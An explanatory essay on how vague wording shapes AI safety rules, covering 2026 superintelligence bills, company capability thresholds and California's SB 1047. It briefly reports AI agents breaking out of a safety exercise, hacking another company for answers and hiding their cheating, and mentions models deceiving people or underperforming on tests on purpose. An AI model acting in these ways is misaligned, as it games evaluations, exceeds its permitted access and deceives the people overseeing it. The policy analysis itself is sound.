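Once the proposal included specific numbers, readers objected that they were too strict. One calculated that 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training run at the time, and suggested allowing about 64. Others feared that a decades-long halt would slow safety research, because researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models, or that the agreement would collapse before the halt was due to end. Readers still asked what the research clause meant. One sympathetic reader summarised it as a committee that decides what counts as forbidden research, and a member of the MIRI team admitted that the team did not yet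 have good answers about the details.

The complaints changed with the wording, which suggests that these readers were sincerely worried about vagueness. But many of them already wanted some kind of slowdown, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether an opponent such as Krishnan would accept any version.

The draft also supports part of Ball's argument. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up America's lead in AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think less than the present course does. One of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a "globally-monitored AI development project", which sounds similar to the authorised monopoly Ball warned about. Someone could support the October statement and still reject the whole plan.

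### Two bills in 2026

American legislators have since tried two different triggers for restrictions. The first is the construction of new AI data centres, which a bill from March would prohibit, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill cites both public appeals. Officials can identify a data centre under construction much more easily than a superintelligence, but the same data centre might be used for a hospital's diagnostic software or for a dangerous training run.

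The second bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, defines superintelligence by its capabilities. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, gives two alternative definitions. One, much like MIRI's, covers systems that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The other covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so.

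That second definition is much wider than the one in the October statement, which required AI to beat all humans at nearly everything. "Superintelligence" generally means AI beyond human level, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, but this wording also covers systems that only match humans. It does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. On a loose reading, it might cover models already on sale. A developer could face up to 20 years in prison depending on how "broad" is interpreted. MIRI's draft avoids this vagueness by tying its presumption to a number.

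The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Banning precursors follows the lawyer's advice, but these characteristics do not set exact limits. Deception is already common enough to make the category very wide. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident, cited by Sanders, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers, and tried to hide their cheating.

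The early objections that Roll Call reported were not about vagueness. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A better definition would not resolve that objection. President Trump, speaking at the United Nations that week, said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake".

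## Dangerous-capability thresholds in company safety policies

Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the government would decide which AI capabilities are too dangerous to allow. The leading AI companies already publish their own lists of dangerous capabilities and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish something similar.

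### If a model can do this, then

In a policy of this kind, a company names a dangerous capability, describes how it will look for it, and commits to a response if a model has it. The response may be stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a halt to training. For example, a company might promise to filter a model's answers and guard its weights against theft before selling access, if the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

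Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted a way to handle risks that don't exist when the policy is written but could appear quickly. People who disagree about whether a dangerous model will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. But they also have to agree on whether one has arrived, and that depends on how the threshold is worded.

The table gives one biological threshold from each of three companies. Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in early December 2026. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the threshold OpenAI adopted in April 2025. Google DeepMind's is from the framework it published in September 2025.

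| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it can | Words that need judgment | What narrows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "significantly", "basic", "serious potential" | An example of a basic background, an undergraduate science degree |
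| OpenAI | give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful", "novice" | A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | give actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "uplift", "severe" | A set of reference scenarios |

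OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 is useful because a company that compared each model only with the one before might find every step too small to be "meaningful", even when the steps add up to a great deal of help. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "expected harm", which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but it contains no figure for either.

The promised response can be vague too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The High threshold for cyberattacks is "pretty vague", according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which also finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse.

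### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to apply its biological threshold in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. The threshold's wording was nearly the same then as it is now, although it also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. A model that crossed the threshold needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic had never used before.

One of its tests was a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task when a model helps them. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% (±13 percentage points), and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%. The group with Opus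 4 averaged 63% (±13 points), about 2.5 times the internet group's score.

Anthropic had estimated beforehand how likely an attacker was to succeed at each main step of acquiring a weapon. It concluded that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's headline result in the trial was within the acceptable range.

The groups were so small, though, that the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or above 6 (76% against 12%), taking the margins at face value. The result is therefore consistent with a harmless model and with one well past the danger threshold. The trial also measured written plans, and many people who can write a plan would fail to carry it out in a laboratory. In the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models did no better overall than novices with the internet.

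Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but that it could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 on 22 May with the ASL-3 protections. These included programs called classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous biology, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic acted on a doubt because its policy had, since October 2024, required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. When Anthropic couldn't make that case, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to use a vague word in a safety rule. "Significantly" still has borderline cases, but the company knows how to handle them. Courts do something similar when they acquit a defendant whose guilt is uncertain.

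The default worked partly because, as Anthropic later wrote, it could adopt the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost without waiting for other companies. Anthropic had also eased one requirement eight days before the release, so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. It argued that the dangers at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but being able to redefine a safeguard a week before it is due gives a company a lot of freedom.

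A clear decision also didn't guarantee that the safeguards would run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an August 2026 disclosure that the biological classifiers had not covered contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, a gap that no rewording of the threshold would have prevented.

OpenAI has resolved doubts in the same direction. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. In August 2026 it faced a harder case with Astra, a model then in development. Under the policy, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general instruction.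 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI did not have to decide how many systems count as "many" before it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's agentic uses for risky actions.

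### Whether outsiders can check

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is a fair standard for judging the wording of their policies.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades companies' risk management, thought Anthropic moved away from that standard in October 2024, when the second version of its policy replaced several exact requirements with general ones. The first version had specified, for example, a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power and a new round of tests every three months. SaferAI objected that outsiders could not verify compliance with the new qualitative descriptions, and lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

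*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, and no policy scored above 35%. Hardly any company had said in numbers how much risk it would tolerate or named a capability that would make it stop development.

Anthropic defended the 2024 change by arguing that fixed tests go out of date. A test written a year ahead may miss a new danger or flag a harmless model as dangerous. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, which lists the times the company broke the letter of the first version, gives this some support. One round of tests was three days late, a delay the company said had improved their quality. In another case, it replaced placeholder tasks with better ones, though the policy's ambiguous wording might not have allowed this. It also turned out that nobody could measure the safety margin with confidence.

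These breaches were minor, and a company that has to admit them may reasonably want a more sensible rule. But they were visible only because the rule was exact. Anyone can see that a test is three days late, whereas a much larger failure could go unnoticed under a standard like "sufficiently far" from a threshold. A better rule might have kept the deadline and allowed a short extension with a published reason.

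Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer reads the thresholds literally. He expects the company to change a threshold or find some way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. He would still prefer companies to honour a threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count. If a company can set a threshold aside whenever it is confident that a crossing doesn't matter, the threshold gives little protection to outsiders, who worry most about a company that is confident and wrong.

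### Putting a number on the risk

If "significantly" is too vague, a company could state how much risk it will accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this a risk threshold and distinguish it from a capability threshold, which describes only what a model can do. They define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For instance, a risk threshold might require that a model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. They also classify Google's 2018 promise to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" as a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

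Other industries use exact thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Even this mature system of numerical limits leaves the wide range between those two figures to judgment.

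Koessler and colleagues argue that a company will find it harder to persuade itself that a profitable risk is acceptable if it has set a risk threshold in advance. They add that a threshold leaves open which safeguards to use, so the company can choose better ones as they appear.

The numbers are hard to estimate, however. A rule might forbid any release that adds more than one chance in 100,000 per year of a biological attack that kills thousands. To apply it, an analyst would have to estimate how many groups will try, how likely each is to get past the model's safeguards, how often the model's help would turn a failure into a success, and how often a success would kill that many people, then multiply the four estimates. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. With a best estimate of one in 100,000, the true risk could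 be anywhere from about one in 8 million to about one in 1,200.

Aircraft engineers make the same kind of calculation, but they can test a valve thousands of times and study decades of accidents. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and past attempts without AI are too few and too different to substitute for one. Model capabilities also change faster than anyone can collect the data. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A policy could then state an exact figure and still leave the company discretion over how it calculates the risk.

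Choosing the limit is also a moral decision. A model that slightly raises the chance of an epidemic may also speed up vaccine research, and someone has to decide how much added risk the faster research justifies. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide this. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Anthropic attempted something like this when it derived its figures of 2.8 and 5 for the uplift trial from a model of how an attack would succeed.

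In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest ways to set thresholds despite the uncertainty. They recommend a margin of safety, so that a model crosses a threshold before the danger is certain. To decide whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial", they say a company should compare the model with an appropriate base case, such as what people could do without it. They also want companies to decide what likelihood of harm they will tolerate at each level of severity. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds because companies that wait for better data may not set a limit until after the harm has occurred.

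They don't give definitive probabilities themselves, and they warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear threshold. Critics therefore can't fairly demand a reliable probability from a company when nobody knows how to calculate one, but the company can still publish its estimate, its margin of safety and what it will do if the estimate is too uncertain to use. Most of the policies fall well short of that.

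### What changed in February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating research, defined as the ability to fully do the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The company added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which no longer contained that threshold.

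Anthropic said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was its main example. Models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had applied the safeguards anyway, but thought this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act.

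The biggest change in Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was that it dropped the language promising a halt. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had promised the public that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from stronger measures that it recommended for the whole industry, such as security good enough to stop theft by most governments. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

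Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Its main argument was that a careful developer that stopped alone would let careless ones take the lead. That argument would apply equally to a perfectly clear threshold, because Anthropic would still have faced competitors who kept going.

Ambiguity probably mattered more because the consequences of crossing a threshold had become so severe. Williams and Freund report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause. In May 2025 the safeguards were nearly ready, so the company could more easily resolve its doubt in favour of caution. If crossing a threshold means a halt, the same doubt gives a company reason to keep testing or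 to rewrite the rule.

Several people objected. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. That is a good argument for thresholds, even somewhat arbitrary ones. Williams and Freund were also "rather negative" at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pause was binding. From the second version of the policy onward, an "escape clause" in a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards reached, or was about to reach, one of its thresholds. The first version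 had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".

Williams and Freund came to a more positive view, mainly because of two new kinds of document. Anthropic has to publish risk reports every three to six months that give its overall assessment and justify continuing. It also lists its safety goals in a public roadmap. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep. But they noted that Anthropic would still set its own goals and largely judge its own progress.

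The reports give critics an argument to examine, and an outside expert can judge it without an exact threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. However, Anthropic must seek such a review only in limited circumstances and doesn't have to follow the advice.

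OpenAI had handled hard-to-measure dangers differently in its own April 2025 revision, which made measurability one of the conditions for placing a risk in a category with formal thresholds. Dangers that didn't yet qualify, such as a model deliberately underperforming on tests, went on a list for further research. This keeps vague thresholds out of the policy, but a serious risk can go without a threshold because nobody has found a good way to measure it.

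### "Double the rate of progress"

Version 3.0 kept a higher threshold for automated research, and this one was numerical. It applied to a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These are different, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic resolved the ambiguity by choosing the first meaning.

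The current policy gives an example of the doubling. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so a company that achieves this in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to settle a case the wording had left open. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this should not count. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace from before that help. It must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic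 admitted in the list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

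This threshold was hard to apply because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models, and the estimated speedup was close enough to 2 that small differences in method could decide whether the threshold was met. The meaning of "double" was never in dispute, and a more exact definition would help only if someone could also measure what it refers to.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because its test is whether Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements are available only after the research is done. But outsiders have more difficulty checking a forecast, and Zinner points out that some of Anthropic's are confidential. The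 announcement is also some evidence for the argument, made by defenders of the new policy, that Anthropic would be more candid about crossing a threshold if crossing it no longer threatened to stop its work.

The consequences of crossing the threshold are less clear. The policy requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports that cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. But this crossing concerned the company's expected pace of progress, and a day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A reader could reasonably conclude that the company had crossed the threshold but none of its models had. Anthropic's plans at this stage include keeping logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for signs of trouble, and doing ambitious research on security.

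On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should, but requires a delay in only two situations: when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when its competitors have all shown that they can contain the risk and Anthropic has not yet done so. Anthropic decides whether the evidence for either situation is strong enough.

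## California's SB 1047

Anthropic could keep rewriting its thresholds because it had set them itself, but courts would have had the final say on the meaning of California's Senate Bill 1047, which addressed the same dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes such as biological attacks. Trade groups soon complained that its duties were unclear, and Wiener and the legislature's committees kept revising the disputed wording. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions. Both houses passed the last one in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

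### What changed between February and August

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), imposed duties on developers before they trained a model. A developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to one, even after later modifications. If so, it certified its reasons under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. If not, it needed safeguards before training, including protection against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue more specific requirements.

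The table compares this version with the final one, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Subject | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as such a model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million |
| The danger | "Hazardous capability": the model could enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model | "Critical harm": a listed harm that the model causes or "materially" enables |
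| How safe is safe enough | Reasonably exclude the danger, or have a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against it | Take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk |
| Statements to the state | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no criminal penalty |
| Updating the definition | No power to update, but the performance clause could reach more efficient models | A state agency resets the compute figures from 2027, but not the dollar figures |

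### Judging a model before it exists

Probably the best argument against the February text was that it required developers to declare a model safe before they could train it. In April the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained of "confusing and infeasible requirements" (CalChamber 2024). It called this one a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer has to train a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

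The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, pointed out that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer only had to decide whether it could make the safety determination. If it couldn't, which the committee expected would usually be the case, it could still train the model with safeguards. But the coalition's objection had more merit than this reply allowed, because another clause required developers to refrain from training if an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe remained, which they would also have had to judge in advance. The final text prohibited only the use or release of such a model.

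The coalition also objected that a developer had to "incorporate all covered guidance". This included "industry best practices" and the standards of organisations that the bill did not name, so a company could not be sure it had found them all. Wiener had deliberately left the list open because the field was changing quickly. The Senate committee accepted that reason but conceded that the language was "arguably overly vague". It also worried that "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions that people would struggle to interpret the bill. The final version kept the reference to industry best practices but weakened the duty, so that developers only had to "consider" them.

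By June the safety determination had become an optional "limited duty exemption". CalChamber repeated its catch-22 argument almost word for word, and this time it persuaded the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which agreed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists". The committee removed the exemption, which made the bill clearer but also stricter, because every developer of a covered model would have the full set of duties.

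The committee also clarified the June draft's requirement that developers "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After consulting a dictionary, the committee's staff worried that this might only require a developer to try its best not to release the model, so the wording was changed to "shall not". The old wording was too vague to bind developers, who might have preferred it for that reason.

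### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Under the February bill, a model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause one of four kinds of harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model. These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and any other threat of "comparable severity".

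The trade coalition called this a novel concept that matched no national standard. The word "significantly" is as open to dispute here as in the company thresholds. The Assembly committee was more concerned that the comparison excluded too much. If an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its developer could argue that anyone could have done the same with a kitchen knife.

The committee therefore dropped "hazardous capability" and wrote the bill around "critical harm", which the earlier text had defined only by referring to the list of harms under "hazardous capability". It kept a narrower exception for harms caused by information that was already public, which the final version described as information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources.

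This solved the problem of the robot but created a new borderline case. A forum post, *My takes on SB 1047*, noted that the "ordinary person" of tort law seems to know very little about technical subjects. If a model explains a freely available but jargon-filled scientific paper to someone who wants to make a weapon, it is unclear whether that information was already accessible to an ordinary person. The post suggested that a court would then have to ask whether the harm would have happened without the model, which is close to the comparison the committee had removed.

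The catch-all category stayed in the bill through every rewrite, and its final wording covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. One reader, commenting on a guide to the bill, feared that judges would interpret this in whatever way was politically convenient. Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, was confident that courts would hold to the text. Courts usually read a catch-all in light of the examples before it, which here were mass casualties and half a billion dollars of damage, so a prosecutor could hardly have used the phrase against an offensive chatbot.

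The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but told the Senate committee that the $500 million figure, the most exact part of the list, was very high and would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". A court could add up the damage after an attack, but a developer testing a model beforehand could only guess whether an attack would cause $400 million or $600 million in damage.

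### Which models, and whose changes

The February definition of a "covered model" set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. To account for more efficient training, it also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on commonly used benchmarks. The trade coalition said there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The Senate committee agreed that it lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

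This complaint was fair, because a developer would have had to predict how its untrained model would score on unnamed tests, then compare that prediction with the score of a model that nobody had built. According to Wiener, the largest models at the time had used only about 10^25 operations.

By June the drafters had removed the performance clause. A covered model now had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs at average cloud prices, and a developer could calculate both figures itself. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an analysis from the think tank Brookings, explains that the drafters added the cost figure so that the bill would not cover smaller companies as computing became cheaper. The change made the bill clearer, but it no longer covered efficient models that performed as well with less computation.

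The coalition had also predicted that any fixed threshold would be obsolete within a year. The Assembly committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division change the compute figure by regulation from 2027. The committee expected that the figure might need to rise or fall, because a 10^26 model could turn out harmless and a 10^25 model could one day be dangerous. The division would have to follow the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and it could not change the $100 million cost threshold. If the price of a 10^26 training run fell below that, only the legislature could bring such models back under the law. In August the power passed to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member expert board to approve its regulations.

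Critics had a stronger case when they objected to developers' responsibility for changes that other people make to a model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Under the June amendments, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until somebody had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety up to that point. It cited leaked, perhaps unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If both figures are right, an outsider can begin to change a model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used.

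This objection was about the burden on the developer, which would have known that it was responsible but not how to prevent the harm. The final bill reduced the duty to reasonable care and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on heavy fine-tuning responsible for the resulting model.

The new figure was exact, but it created a drafting problem. Read literally, the final definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a copy with lighter fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Brookings reports that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A copy altered this way seems to fall outside the definition, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended.

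### What critics said the bill required

Some of the best-known complaints were about duties that the bill didn't contain. Brookings examined four of them two days before the veto.

An earlier version of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" from developers, and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Opponents still often said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their model would cause a catastrophe. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology called this "virtually impossible" in an open letter, and Brookings agreed. The researchers could fairly have asked how much assurance would be enough, but critics instead gave a vague phrase a strict meaning that the text explicitly ruled out. Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped to get the phrase removed.

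The second claim was that honest mistakes could send developers to prison. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained of "vague requirements" in its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* and noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. The page quoted an example from Dean Ball, who later criticized the superintelligence statement. In it, a hacker with poor English writes his own malicious code but asks a chatbot for a polished email that will trick staff at a wastewater plant into giving up their passwords. Ball thought the chatbot's developer might face an investigation for perjury, even though it had no way of knowing what the email was for. He compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

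To convict someone of perjury, however, a prosecutor must show that the person knew the statement was false. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", Wiener replied. The bill's loose wording would have made a conviction even harder, because it is difficult to prove that someone knew an assurance was not "reasonable". But an investigation can frighten a company even if a conviction is unlikely, and some people warned that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the provision. The drafters replaced the perjury provision with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government.

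Critics had a better case on the "kill switch". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would destroy open-source AI, since they can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The June amendments applied the duty to modified models only if they were "controlled by a developer", but applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings accepted that this could have caused confusion. The final text added the same limit for covered models, so the ambiguity behind Li's complaint, or others like it, was real but easy to fix.

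The last and perhaps most widespread misstatement was that the bill applied to start-ups and academics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) warned Wiener of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry and claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. The June amendments did set the fine-tuning limit in operations, with no dollar figure. But if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the limit of 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million, far more than most start-ups could spend on adapting somebody else's model.

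### "Reasonable care" and what it means for an AI developer

Anthropic made a different objection to "reasonable assurance" in a July letter. It opposed letting the state penalise a company, before any harm had happened, for testing that did not provide that assurance. According to a forum comment, *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, Anthropic argued in the letter that the industry was "still iterating to determine best practices". It wanted the law to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead.

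In August the drafters replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" and limited most penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. They also listed four factors for a court to treat as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks.

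Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a defence of the August version, explains it as the care a reasonable person would take in a similar situation. Lawfare points out that AI developers already owe this duty to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, so a victim could sue a careless developer without a new law. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, saw the bill as a step towards judging the people who build AI systems rather than only the systems. Brookings thought the change to reasonable care would probably lead to less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, since courts had applied the standard for centuries.

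Those centuries of cases are about things like carts, surgery and slippery floors. When a patient sues a surgeon, other surgeons can testify about what they would have done. In 2024 only a few companies were training models near the bill's threshold, and their safety methods were new and changed with nearly every release. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that the standard of care is hard to define even for ordinary software, which is one reason people have rarely managed to sue its makers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, favours negligence law for advanced models but wants courts to extend it in several ways. A developer in 2024 could not have known which extensions judges would adopt.

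A court doesn't need an established custom to find a company careless. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most other tugs had none either. The bill would also have helped a custom develop by requiring developers to publish their protocols, with redactions, so a court could compare them. But if all the leading companies skipped the same expensive test, none of them would look careless by comparison.

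Every version of the bill also required each developer's protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The statute would set a vague standard, and each company would turn it into its own exact rules. This resembles Hart's arrangement for workplace safety, except that the regulated company, rather than an agency, writes the rules.

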